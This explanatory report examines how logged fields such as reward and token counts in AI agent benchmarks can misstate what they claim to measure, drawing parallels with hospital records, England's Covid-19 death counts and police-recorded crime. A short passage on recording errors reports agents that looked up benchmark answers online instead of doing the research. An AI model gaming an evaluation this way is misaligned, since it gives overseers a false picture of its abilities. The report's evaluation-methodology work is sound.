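# Log field semantics and validity in AI agent evaluations

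## What a logged field records and how it becomes a metric

Scores in AI agent evaluations come from logged fields. A logged field is a named value, such as reward, tokens or status, that software records while an agent runs or people use it. In one airline customer-service test, the reward field was zero for about half of one agent's attempts because the grading code had never run on them, and a public leaderboard counted those attempts as failures. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, later graded them and found that the agent had solved some of the tasks.

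An AI agent is a system that plans and acts toward a goal with little human help, usually a language model with access to tools. Benchmarks test agents on fixed sets of tasks. Reports on deployed products describe what agents do for real users, such as how long they run, how often people approve their actions, and how much of their code ends up in a project. In both settings, people compute a number, called a metric, from logged fields and use it to measure a construct, which is what they want to know, such as whether the agent solved the task. But a field holds only what some code wrote under some condition. A name like "reward" or "merged" suggests more than that, and when the name doesn't match what the code does, a score, a cost or a ranking can be wrong with no visible sign.

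### The parts of an agent evaluation

The model is the language model itself. The scaffold turns it into an agent and consists of the prompts, the tools and the loop that feeds each tool's result back to the model. In Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of "an agent" always means a test of the model and the scaffold together. An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task. The harness runs the agent on the tasks, logs what happens and calls the grader, the code or model that decides whether an episode succeeded. In conversational tests, a second language model, called the simulated user, often plays the customer.

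Each episode is stored as a trajectory, a record of its messages and actions. The trajectory can differ from the actual outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the database contains no reservation. Many harnesses also log smaller units of work, called spans. A span might cover one model call, and it may contain child spans for the calls inside it. If a scaffold calls a wrapper library that calls the model provider's client library, a tracing tool can log both a parent span and a child span for a single response.

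Terminology varies, and Anthropic's guide calls the scaffold an "agent harness". Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, acknowledge that the boundaries between components are unclear in practice, since benchmarks often ship with scaffolds and model providers build tool calling into their interfaces. Fields in the same record may therefore come from code that several groups wrote at different times and for different reasons.

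### TAU-bench Airline and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Several of the best-documented cases involve one benchmark, TAU-bench, and the same leaderboard. Yao, Shinn and colleagues built TAU-bench at the company Sierra to test customer-service agents (*τ-bench*, 2024). Its airline part has 50 tasks that use an invented database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A simulated user follows an instruction, hidden from the agent, that specifies who the customer is and what they want. The agent has to follow a written airline policy, and it can read or change the database only through 13 tools, six of which write to it.

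An episode ends when the simulated user sends a stop marker or when the agent calls a terminating tool, for instance one that transfers the customer to a human. The grader then computes

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the reference solution produces, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Each factor is otherwise 0, so either kind of failure brings the reward to zero. In an example from the benchmark's retail part, a customer wants to return a water bottle, exchange two other items and hear how much money each option would save. The reward is 1 only if the return of the bottle is the sole change to the database and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" both appear in the agent's messages.

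The leaderboard is HAL, which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) present in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They wanted a shared harness that would spare researchers common implementation bugs and report cost alongside accuracy. They ran 21,730 episodes with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, logged the model calls with a tracing library called Weave and released the trajectories. On TAU-bench Airline they ran models under Tool Calling, a scaffold for this benchmark, and Generalist, which works unchanged on several benchmarks. In March 2026, HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page had 26 rows. The top row gave OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, an accuracy of 56.00% and a cost of $11.36. HAL had already stopped adding new models by then, and newer models have overtaken all those in the table, but the software that produced the accuracy and cost columns is still worth examining.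 Liu argues that if such errors could occur on a leaderboard whose makers had pressed for rigorous evaluation, carelessness does not explain them.

### Four steps from an event to a metric

With one run over 50 tasks, 56.00% means that 28 tasks received a reward of one and 22 received zero. Each reward went through four steps before the percentage was reported.

A logged field starts with an event, such as the agent changing a reservation, the simulated user signing off, or the conversation closing. The event that triggers recording may not be the one that interests the analyst. For example, an airline customer cares about the state of the database, but the grader starts only when the conversation formally ends. If an agent rebooks the passenger correctly but then stops in a way that the benchmark's code does not recognise as an ending, the grader does not start.

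A recording rule, which consists of the condition under which software writes the field and the procedure that sets its value, then writes a value. For the TAU-bench reward, the condition is that the episode has ended. The procedure resets the data, replays the reference actions, compares the two databases and searches the agent's messages for the required strings. If the procedure is faulty, the field holds a bad verdict. If the condition is never met, there is no verdict, and as Liu notes, evaluation software usually stores a missing grade as a failure. Readers then can't tell whether a zero came from an agent that failed or a grader that never ran. A leaderboard can let them distinguish the two by printing the graded fraction, the share of episodes that reached the grader.

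Storage and aggregation change the value further. The harness stores the reward with the trajectory and averages it over tasks. It also adds up tokens over spans and multiplies the total by a price. If it adds parent spans to their child spans, it can count one response twice. A leaderboard accumulates rows over months, while scaffolds and graders change every few weeks, so one column may hold results for a February model and a July model that different versions of the grading code scored. A maintainer can re-grade the older trajectory by scoring the stored record with a different version of the grader or the task data, but the result is right only if the new code reads the old file correctly.

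Finally, an analyst interprets the number as a measure of a construct, such as success, and this interpretation can be wrong even if all the software worked. Yao and colleagues warn that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent might issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but leaves the database in the correct state. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of TAU-bench's successor, divides the quality of such an episode into whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy and whether it was right to commit to its action. A single score may track some of these much more closely than others, so a reader who takes it to mean "success" needs to know which ones it tracks.

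Question-answering benchmarks leave less room for logging errors because one function compares a string to a reference once, and the comparison rarely depends on anything the model did before answering. In an agent evaluation, the agent's own behaviour can decide whether the grader runs, and several layers of software log each call. The resulting errors are usually hard to notice, since a skipped grade appears as a zero and a call counted twice produces a cost figure of ordinary size.

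### Recording errors and other reasons a score can mislead

Kirgis and colleagues used language models as judges to review the 50 tasks in TAU-bench Airline, checked the results by hand, and found errors in 25. Nine have a reference solution that conflicts with the airline policy, eight give ambiguous instructions, and eight have database or grading errors. Excluding those tasks raised the average chance that a model would solve a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. For most of the excluded tasks, the reward field had correctly recorded that the agent did not match the answer key.

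A reward rule can also be wrong when the task itself is good. Liu cites UTBoost, a 2025 study of the coding benchmark SWE-bench by Yu and colleagues. The study added test cases that caught wrong patches the original tests had let through, and the leaderboard's ranking changed.

Contamination is a separate problem, in which the agent has seen test material beforehand. HAL removed the results for a third airline scaffold, Few Shot, in December 2025 because the demonstrations in its prompt included examples from the test set. Some agents also cheat. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on a web-research benchmark in which agents looked up the reference answers online, on the dataset site Hugging Face or in papers, instead of doing the research.

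In all of these situations, the log may accurately record what the grader decided. A recording error can occur even when the task is sound, the rule is right and the agent is honest. The field either misstates the verdict or correctly states something other than what its name suggests. Better tests or a better answer key will not fix that, so somebody has to recalculate the value from lower-level records. Recording errors are not always easy to tell apart from errors in the rule. The "grading artifacts" that Kirgis and colleagues list include a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from the evaluation group METR, that led to a 16% underestimate for one Claude model. Without the code, it is hard to say whether such a bug is in the rule or in the recording.

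### Construct validity and secondary data

A test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon its makers intend it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things like personality, which nobody can verify directly, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to benchmarks for language models. Reliability is a separate property, the agreement between measurements under the same conditions. A logged field can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, if the grader never runs on a certain kind of episode, the field will hold zero every time, which is perfectly reliable but gives an analyst no information about the agent.

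Most log analysts work with what epidemiologists call secondary data, which someone collected for a purpose other than the study that uses them. Health records are the standard example. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) points out that hospitals keep them for medical record keeping, scheduling and billing. Much of an agent log is similar. Token counts serve billing, a status code helps engineers find faults, and a merge flag helps developers run a repository. The reward field was written for evaluation, but for conversations that end in a certain way, so anyone who uses it to compare scaffolds that end conversations differently has changed its purpose. The definition in *Diabetes Surveillance in Germany* covers this case, because it also counts data as secondary when researchers analyse them in a way that differs from the original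 reason for collecting them.

In 1991 Johan van der Lei proposed a "1st Law of Medical Informatics" that would forbid using data beyond their original purpose, because outsiders easily misread them. Peek and Rodrigues (2018), in *Three controversies in health data science*, support the law with a study in which primary care physicians updated their patients' problem lists in anywhere from 5% to 60% of encounters, so a missing diagnosis meant something different for each physician. They also cite studies that would have been impossible without reusing data, such as one that followed 10.9 million Australians to estimate the cancer risk from CT scans. Applied to AI agents, the law would rule out most research on logs, and repeating the runs for each new question is expensive. The physicians' example supports a weaker rule, that analysts should learn how a field is recorded in practice before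 using it to make comparisons.

### How recording alone can create a gap

Misclassification means recording a case in the wrong category, for example storing a solved task as a failure. Two rates describe it. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true positives that the log has as positives, in this setting the share of solved tasks with a recorded success. Specificity (Sp) is the share of true negatives that the log has as negatives, so the share of failed tasks with a recorded failure. If an agent truly succeeds on a share p of its tasks, the logged success rate will on average be

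p_obs = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Se·p is the share of tasks that were solved and logged as successes, and (1 − Sp)(1 − p) is the share that failed but were logged as successes. Goldstein and colleagues use the formula for diagnosis codes in health records. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it for language models that grade other models' answers.

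A judge's errors can bias measured accuracy in either direction. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%. At exactly 75%, false positives and false negatives cancel, so the average is correct even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

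When sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are the same for every agent, misclassification distorts comparisons only mildly. It multiplies every true gap by Se + Sp − 1, so the agents' order stays the same as long as that factor is positive, apart from sampling noise. With Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.95, the factor is 0.8, and a true lead of ten points appears as eight. Misclassification distorts comparisons far more when it is differential, meaning that the error rates differ between the groups being compared.

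Two hypothetical agents each truly solve 60 of 100 tasks, and specificity is 0.95 for both. Sensitivity is 0.85 for Agent A, which ends its episodes the way the harness expects, and 0.60 for Agent B, which often does not.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks truly solved | 60 | 60 |
| Solved tasks logged as successes | 51 | 36 |
| Failed tasks logged as successes | 2 | 2 |
| Logged success rate | 53% | 38% |

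Recording alone has produced a gap of 15 points, which is the difference in sensitivity (0.25) times the true success rate (0.60). Recording can also reverse a ranking. If agent B truly solved 75 of the 100 tasks, its logged rate would be about 46%, seven points below A's, even though its true rate would be 15 points higher. To match A's logged rate, B would have to solve 87% of the tasks. Running 10,000 tasks instead of 100 would not remove the false gap. The error bars would narrow around 53% and 38%, which would make the gap look more certain.

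Goldstein and colleagues consider differential misclassification, rather than equal error rates, the most defensible default because validation studies are usually small and leave the rates uncertain. The case seems stronger for agents, because scaffolds differ in the behaviours that determine what the harness writes, such as how they end a conversation or which library they call. The log contains neither error rate. To estimate them, someone has to check a validation sample, a random subset of the records, against better evidence. An analyst can then use those estimates to invert the formula and calculate the true rate from the logged one.

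## Health records: laboratory tests and death counts that meant something else

Epidemiologists have long dealt with error rates that differ between groups, because hospitals and health agencies record some people much more closely than others. A hospital database holds a patient's white blood cell count only if a clinician ordered the test. In 2020, England's daily Covid-19 figures included a death only if the person had tested positive. Researchers have measured how much each of these rules affected the numbers.

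### What a laboratory test order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how much of the information in a laboratory record comes from the patient's body and how much from the way a hospital works. They included all 669,452 eligible patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated in the year from July 2005. They then checked whether the hospitals' records listed each patient as alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 kinds of laboratory test, they randomly selected one test from each patient who had received that kind, which gave them about 8.9 million observations.

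They then split each observation into its result, including any flag for an abnormally high or low value, and its timing. The timing consisted of the hour, the day of the week and, for repeat tests, the time since the patient last had the same test. All their models also accounted for age, sex and race.

They began by ignoring the test results. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), merely having the test on record was associated with the odds of survival. For 211 of these tests, patients who had received the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, patients who had received the test were more likely to survive. These include cholesterol and prostate tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups.

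The timing of a white blood cell test can strongly affect what its result indicates about survival. Overall, patients with normal counts survived more often than those with abnormal counts. The reverse was true when the tests being compared were taken at different times of day or at different intervals after a previous test.

| White blood cell count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|
| Normal, at 4 am | 85.4% |
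| Abnormally low, at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick people in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood test within a day unless something worries them. The hour of a test and the time until the next one therefore partly reflect how worried the doctor was, even though the hour itself has no effect on the patient. That worry is based on the examination, the patient's complaint and the doctor's experience, most of which isn't recorded in the database in any other form.

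Agniel and colleagues also compared how well timing and results predicted survival, for 210 kinds of test that patients had received at least twice. For 36 of them, neither improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the remaining 174, which is 68% of those tests and 56% of all 210. The results were still useful, since the best model for 127 of the tests used both.

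The models were deliberately simple and left out diagnoses, drugs and smoking, so the timing of a test partly stood in for this missing information. Early-morning tests come mostly from patients already in hospital, and adjusting for this explained some, but not all, of the effect of the hour. The levels of a few substances in the blood also vary over the day. The 68% therefore describes what happens when an analyst uses raw records without considering how they were produced. It does not show that doctors should rely on the time of a test more than on its result.

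The study builds on work by George Hripcsak and David Albers, who argued that a health record reflects a patient's true state only indirectly, through the process that produced the record. If a patient has no white cell count on file, the most likely reason is that nobody saw a need for one, so the gap is evidence about the patient's health. An analyst who drops such patients, or fills in an average value, discards that evidence and may bias the result. Dropping agent episodes without a grade, or filling in an average grade, carries the same risk.

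### Public Health England's count of Covid-19 deaths

Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, began publishing a daily count of Covid-19 deaths in all settings on 29 April 2020. Each day it checked National Health Service records for deaths among everyone in England who had ever had a laboratory-confirmed positive test. It also used reports from hospitals, local health teams and death registrations. The count included anyone who had tested positive and later died, whatever the cause of death and however long ago the test.

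PHE chose this rule to make sure it did not underestimate deaths early in the epidemic, as it explained in *Behind the headlines* (2020), a post now on the blog of its successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). The rule also made the count consistent and fast, because it required only a positive test and a death, with no judgement about cause.

In *Why no-one can ever recover from COVID-19 in England* (2020), published on 16 July, Loke and Heneghan pointed out that a patient who left hospital cured and was hit by a bus three months later would still count as a Covid-19 death. They estimated that PHE was still monitoring about 80,000 recovered patients in the community. With long enough follow-up, they wrote, everyone who had ever tested positive would be counted in the death toll, which would pass 290,000. They proposed counting only deaths within 21 days of a positive test. Their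 critique prompted the health secretary, Matt Hancock, to order an urgent review the next day.

On 12 August PHE adopted a 28-day limit, which Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland already used. The change cut the UK death total from 46,706 to 41,329, according to the BBC's report *Coronavirus*. All 5,377 deaths removed were in England. Heneghan and Oke (2020), in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*, calculated how the change affected death counts over shorter periods.

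| Deaths in England | Old rule | 28-day limit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total to 12 August 2020 | 42,072 | 36,695 | 13% |
| Deaths that occurred in July | 2,086 | 574 | 72% |
| Reported on 11 August | 100 | 11 | 89% |
| Reported on 12 August | 72 | 15 | 79% |

The correction changed the total only modestly, but anyone using the daily figures to judge whether the epidemic was still killing people would have been badly misled.

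### Why the error grew

The old rule stayed the same from April to August, but the count became a steadily worse measure of current Covid-19 deaths. The list of people who had once tested positive grew every day, and a fairly steady fraction of them died of other causes, while deaths from the virus fell.

In an invented example, if 200,000 people have survived the infection and 5% of them die of something else each year, that is about 27 deaths a day. Those deaths make up 3% of the count when Covid-19 kills 800 people a day, and 73% when it kills 10. Likewise, in the misclassification formula, the count becomes almost entirely false positives as the share of people on the list who die of Covid-19 on a given day approaches zero, even if specificity is constant and very close to 1.

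PHE's own figures fit this account. *Changes to government Covid-19 death data won’t make a big difference* (2020), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that on 15 July, 4,149 of the 40,528 deaths in the count had occurred more than 28 days after a positive test. Four weeks later, 5,377 of 42,072 had. If PHE calculated both figures the same way, about four in five of the deaths added in between occurred after the 28 days. Full Fact's headline was right about the overall toll, but most of those deaths were from the spring, when the rule distorted the count little.

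*Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) reports a related problem in a study of pneumonia patients. A simple automated search of the records came close to a reference standard, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the mortality figure. A low overall error rate does not make a result reliable if the errors are concentrated in the cases that determine it.

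The old rule also distorted comparisons between countries. England's deaths seemed to be declining more slowly than Scotland's, partly because the two countries counted deaths differently. Sheila Bird, a biostatistician who had reviewed the new method for PHE, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated PHE measures to record COVID-19 deaths* that deaths 29 to 60 days after a positive test had recently made up half of England's reported deaths. Scotland did not count such deaths. The different rules caused differential misclassification, and a reader could easily mistake the resulting gap for a difference in the epidemic.

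### What the 28-day limit missed

The new 28-day limit excluded people who died of Covid-19 after five or six weeks in intensive care. PHE checked the excluded deaths against death certificates, on which doctors record the causes. Of 4,219 deaths beyond 28 days, 2,295 (54%) had Covid-19 on the certificate. (PHE also reported that 88% of all 41,598 deaths fell within the limit, which would leave about 5,000 outside it, and did not explain the discrepancy.) By Bird's account, the share with Covid-19 on the certificate fell from 73% for deaths in the fifth and sixth weeks to around 30% after 60 days. No limit can separate the two kinds of death exactly, because a longer one misses fewer Covid-19 deaths but includes more unrelated ones.

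PHE therefore published another measure for England, which counted every death within 60 days of a positive test, and later deaths if the certificate mentioned Covid-19. This removed only 1,668 deaths from the original total. Bird thought using a single cut-off was wrong and wanted to plot early, middle and late deaths separately by the date of the test.

Neither measure could include people who had never been tested, and tests were scarce in March and April 2020, particularly in care homes. *Comparison of two COVID-19 mortality measures used during the pandemic response* (Seghezzo, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports 34,008 deaths in those two months with Covid-19 on the certificate, against 25,427 within 28 days of a positive test. By 10 July 2020, PHE's supposedly inflated total under the old rule was 40,213, while doctors in England had certified 48,388 deaths as involving Covid-19.

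The original count missed deaths in the spring and included unrelated deaths in the summer. These errors partly cancelled out, but the total was still too low, and the daily figures in the summer were too high. Removing the unrelated deaths made the trend much more accurate but moved the total further from the count based on death certificates. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, raised this objection at the time, though he accepted that the new figures might give earlier notice of a rise in deaths. Whether the revision improved the count depends on the construct being measured. The revised count was clearly better for following the epidemic in August but worse for adding up how many people had died.

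The 28-day limit also excluded some deaths after reinfection, because until February 2022 the 28 days ran from a person's first ever positive test. Someone who tested positive in 2020, recovered, caught the virus again in December 2021 and died within a week was not counted. UKHSA's *UK Health Security Agency data series on deaths in people with COVID-19* (2022) describes the correction, which counts the 28 days from the most recent infection. Hardly anyone had been infected twice when PHE chose the original rule, so the flaw had little effect until reinfection became common.

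### Useful for prediction, misleading about causes

Agniel and colleagues argue against stripping the effects of the recording process out of the data. They object to calling these effects noise or a data quality problem, because they carry information that can improve a prediction. A researcher with insurance claims but no test results could, for example, guess which results were abnormal by looking for tests that a doctor soon repeated. Newer prediction models use the same kind of signal. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes one that draws on 39 laboratory measurements, only a few of which are available for any patient at one time. Its designers left the model partial access to which tests each patient had received, and measured separately how much that information contributed.

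The argument holds for prediction but not for questions about causes. As Agniel and colleagues note, no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chance of survival, however well the hour predicts it. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives an example that is harder to spot, in which an analyst compares albumin with crystalloids, two fluids used to treat sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Albumin costs more, so patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis. Among patients on crystalloids, only the most severe cases get the code. An analyst who selects patients by that code will compare a mixed group on albumin with a very sick group on crystalloids, and albumin will look better than it is.

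Even for prediction, a signal of this kind is useful only while the circumstances that produced it last. Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built on their data might work only at the two Boston hospitals, and that such models need updating as practice changes. England's 28-day death count shows how this can happen. It was a faster stand-in for death certificates, cutting the reporting delay from about 11 days to two or three. Seghezzo and colleagues checked the count against certificates for March 2020 to December 2022. Over the whole period, 82.6% of the deaths they could link to a certificate had Covid-19 on it. The share was above 90% for long stretches after testing expanded in 2020.

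Early in 2022, the share of deaths in the English count that death certificates attributed to Covid-19 dropped to 55%, and for the rest of the year it moved between 40% and 50%. The Omicron variant had arrived, causing milder illness in a population with far more immunity. About half of the people in England caught the virus in five months, so many who died of heart disease, cancer or dementia happened to have tested positive shortly before. Seghezzo and colleagues found no sign that changes in testing played a major role. *COVID-19 mortality attenuated during widespread Omicron transmission, Denmark, 2020 to 2022* reports the same shift in a Danish count of deaths within 30 days of a positive test, where the share fell from 60–75% to 25–35%.

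The way doctors fill in death certificates can also change. Reports of deaths involving MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, jumped in England in 2005 after press coverage and an official instruction to doctors about reporting them. Seghezzo and colleagues think doctors may have become less inclined by 2022 to record Covid-19 on certificates, which would make the 28-day count look less accurate than it was. They still consider certificates the better measure of the overall death toll, but would want a fast count as well in a future pandemic. UKHSA made certificates its headline measure in January 2023, as *Changes to the way we report on COVID-19 deaths* (2023) explains, and stopped updating the 28-day count that July.

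## Official statistics: police-recorded crime and changing definitions

The written rules for recording crime in England and Wales stayed largely the same for a decade after 2002, but police officers came to follow them less closely, then more closely again, which changed the published totals. This differs from England's count of Covid-19 deaths, where the epidemic changed under a fixed counting rule. Statisticians can estimate how much of each change in recorded crime came from recording by using a household survey that asks people directly about crime.

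### From an incident to a published total

*Crime-recording* (2014), by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects police forces, describes how a crime comes to be recorded. The victim first decides whether to tell the police. Most reports come by telephone. A call-handler asks some questions, creates an incident report with an opening code such as "burglary", and decides whether to send an officer. In most forces, no crime record exists at this stage.

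The officer who attends then decides whether to record a crime. In some forces, staff at a crime-recording centre create the record from what the officer tells them. The Home Office, the interior ministry, sets the test for recording a crime. If the offence has an identified victim, the police must record it when the reported facts probably amount to a crime in law and no credible evidence contradicts them. The victim doesn't have to want an investigation, and nobody has to prove the allegation. But if a passer-by reports a street robbery and the police can't find the victim, they log an incident without recording a crime. The police record offences without a victim, such as drug possession, only when there is clear evidence.

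The police also decide how many crimes to record. If a burglar steals car keys from a house and then drives off in the owner's car, they record one crime, although the burglar committed two offences. If a gang assaults two people, they record two crimes. The police can later cancel a record, or "no-crime" it, if verifiable new information shows that no crime happened. Each force has a crime registrar with the final say on recording and cancelling. The force sends its figures to the Home Office, which checks them for anomalies. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) then publishes them every quarter, largely as it receives them, so the total depends on what police staff decided about the crimes they heard of.

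### The 2014 inspection

HMIC audited all 43 forces between February and August 2014 to find out how often those decisions were wrong, using reports from the year to October 2013. Auditors read the incident reports, listened to calls, judged whether the rules required a crime record, and checked whether one existed. They chose incidents by opening code because a call about a burglary might end up closed as a "suspicious incident", and a sample based on closing codes would have missed it. They also took extra cases of the rarer offences and weighted the results to match the national mix.

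The auditors found 6,880 crimes that the police should have recorded. After weighting, they estimated that the police had actually recorded 81% of such crimes, give or take two percentage points. The unrecorded 19% came to more than 800,000 crimes a year.

| Type of crime | Recorded | Left unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 67% | 33% |
| Sexual offences | 74% | 26% |
| Criminal damage | 86% | 14% |
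| Burglary | 89% | 11% |
| All audited crime | 81% | 19% |

The middle column gives the sensitivity of police recording for reported crimes. Sensitivity varies by offence, so violence looked rarer relative to burglary in the recorded totals than in the reports. HMIC found little sign of the opposite error, recording crimes that should not have been recorded, and found that 96% of crime records had the right offence category. That figure covers only recorded crimes, so an auditor who sampled crime records instead of incidents would have found few errors and missed the 800,000 unrecorded crimes.

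The share of reported crimes that police recorded varied widely with the route the report took. Crime-recording centres recorded 98% of the crimes that people reported to them directly, though call-handlers mostly sent them the less serious cases. Police recorded 81% of crimes that went through an incident report, and 55% of those held on the separate computer systems that specialist units used, often for referrals from health or social services. HMIC left those systems out of its national estimate, and thought the estimate might be too high as a result.

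Some reports of crime leave no record that can be audited. An HMIC inspector was standing at a police station's front counter when a woman reported the theft of her handbag, £40 and a mobile phone. The clerk told her that no crime would be recorded without the phone's serial number, although no such rule exists. HMIC could never have known about the case if the inspector had not been there.

The police also cancelled records wrongly. Of 3,246 cancellations that the auditors reviewed, 664 were mistakes, including 220 of the 1,077 that concerned rape.

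Forces seemed to differ widely in how much reported crime they recorded. Among crimes that came through incident reports, West Midlands Police had recorded 328 of 332, and Greater Manchester Police 265 of 388. HMIC warned that its samples for individual forces were too small to be reliable, but differences that large would make a force appear to have more crime than another because it recorded crime more carefully.

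HMIC mainly blamed poor supervision and officers who did not know the rules. In its online survey, many officers and staff alleged that colleagues manipulated the figures to meet targets, but none provided firm evidence. Several forces admitted that pressure to meet targets had distorted their recording in the past. That April, a parliamentary committee investigating the same question had called the evidence that targets distort recording incontrovertible.

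### The loss of National Statistics status

In January 2014, shortly before the audit began, the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS, withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from recorded crime figures. It cited "accumulating evidence" that the data might be unreliable, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014). The Authority also objected, in a report quoted in Police Professional's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics*, that ONS did not know enough about the quality of the data to tell users about their limits. Andrew Dilnot, the Authority's chair, told MPs on the Public Administration Select Committee that concerns about the lack of regular audits since 2007–08 went back several years.

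The Authority set ONS 16 requirements for regaining the designation, and Pullinger (2015), in *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, said work on them was well under way. The Authority also issued a quality-assurance toolkit for administrative data in general. In 2024 a review of the series by the Authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, found that forces were recording crime more accurately than in 2014. But the series has not regained the designation, now called "accredited official statistics". ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), published in July, still presents recorded crime as official statistics without accreditation. The inspectorate, since renamed HMICFRS, said in August 2025 that forces still did not record violent crime well enough.

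### Recorded crime and the household survey

The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people aged 16 and over, in their homes, what crimes they have experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police. So changes in police recording can't affect it. For offences that both sources cover, ONS divides the number of crimes the police recorded by the survey's estimate of the number reported to them. If the police recorded every crime reported to them, the ratio would be about 1.

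HMIC reproduces the results. Before the Home Office expanded its counting rules in 1998 and introduced a national recording standard in 2002, the ratio was between 50% and 62%. The 2002 standard required officers to go by the victim's account, and outside auditors checked that they did. The ratio rose to around 90%. The audits ended in 2007. By 2011–12 the ratio had dropped to 71%, and it recovered to 81% in 2013–14, when politicians and the press were paying attention. No change of method explains the fall or the recovery. ONS suggested that officers had gradually stopped complying with the standard and then improved under scrutiny, and HMIC agreed.

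Between 2007–08 and 2012–13, police-recorded crime fell by 32%, while crime measured by survey fell by 19%. The recorded series correctly showed that crime was falling, but made the fall look much steeper than it was.

After that, better recording pushed the police figures up. Excluding fraud and computer misuse, the police recorded 3.6 million crimes in the year to March 2015 and 5.2 million in the year to March 2026, an increase of 44%. The police and survey trends differ most for violence. ONS reported in October 2026 that violence measured by the survey had fallen by 36% in about a decade, from 1.5 million incidents to 939,000. Violent offences recorded by the police had risen greatly since 2015, mainly because recording had improved.

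ONS says that improvements in recording "largely influenced" the rise in the total, but HMIC's estimate suggests that they can't account for all of it. If the police recorded only 81% of reported crimes in the year to March 2015, perfect recording would have raised the total from 3.6 million to about 4.4 million, and that difference is roughly half of the actual increase. Some of the remainder may come from reports that HMIC did not sample, such as calls that the police logged as anti-social behaviour. ONS also mentions new offences and greater willingness to report sexual crimes, and shoplifting rose for some years. The causes are not settled, and in its 2024 report *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*, OSR asked ONS to work out why the two series were diverging.

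The survey is the better source for some crimes, but ONS prefers the police figures for homicide, robbery and offences with weapons. The survey leaves out children under 16, businesses, and people in prisons or care homes, and its interviews understate domestic violence because victims may not want to disclose it. The survey also had quality problems of its own, and regained its accreditation only in 2024.

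### Breaks in the series

A break in a series is a change in definition or practice that makes the figures before and after it measure different things. The recent crime figures contain several breaks, and re-grading benchmark scores can create one in a leaderboard.

In the year to June 2026, recorded robberies of personal property fell by 7%, but total recorded robbery rose by 10%. ONS attributes the rise mainly to better recording of robberies of business property. The published percentages imply that these recorded offences increased by around two thirds. A Home Office change in May 2023 reduced recording requirements. When a victim reports stalking, harassment or coercive control together with another crime by the same person, the police no longer have to record both. Recorded malicious communications offences then fell.

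A count can also jump because of when an event is recorded. The homicide figures include 96 victims of the 1989 crush at the Hillsborough football stadium under April 2016. Anyone who read the series as a count of killings in each year would mistake these deaths for a surge in violence in 2016.

A new national fraud reporting system opened in December 2025 and began to classify as crimes some reports from Cifas, an industry body, that the old system had kept only as information. ONS and the Home Office agreed to suspend the recorded fraud figures while the police aligned the old data with the new.

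The decline in recording after 2007 did not come from a rule change that an analyst could date and mark on a chart, so without the survey it would have been very hard to tell from a real fall in crime. Changes in method can affect survey results too. The share of people who said they had experienced or witnessed anti-social behaviour rose from 35.5% to 40.9% in the year to March 2026, partly because the interviewers' questions had changed.

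### Zhang's two-phase model

*Topics of statistical theory for register-based statistics and data integration* (Zhang, 2012) sets out a two-phase model for sorting such errors in administrative records. In the first phase, statisticians assess data from a single source, such as a register of jobs that a government keeps to pay benefits, against the purpose of the organisation that collected them. In the second, they assess the data that a statistical office uses to produce statistics, from one or more sources, against what those statistics are supposed to describe. Each phase treats measurement (the values) separately from representation (which cases the data include). In an earlier conference version, Zhang names the errors that can arise between one stage and the next.

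| | Measurement | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one: the source | Validity, measurement and processing errors | Frame and selection errors, missing or redundant records |
| Phase two: the statistics | Relevance, mapping and compatibility errors | Coverage, identification and unit errors |

For recorded crime, the largest errors are in phase-one representation. Frame errors are cases that the source should ideally contain but cannot reach, which for the police include every crime that nobody reports. Selection errors are cases within reach that are not registered, such as HMIC's 19%. Wrongly cancelled crimes are missing records. Frame and selection errors compound. The survey suggests that victims reported about 43% of comparable crimes in 2013–14, and if the police recorded 81% of those, only about 35 in every 100 crimes reached the total.

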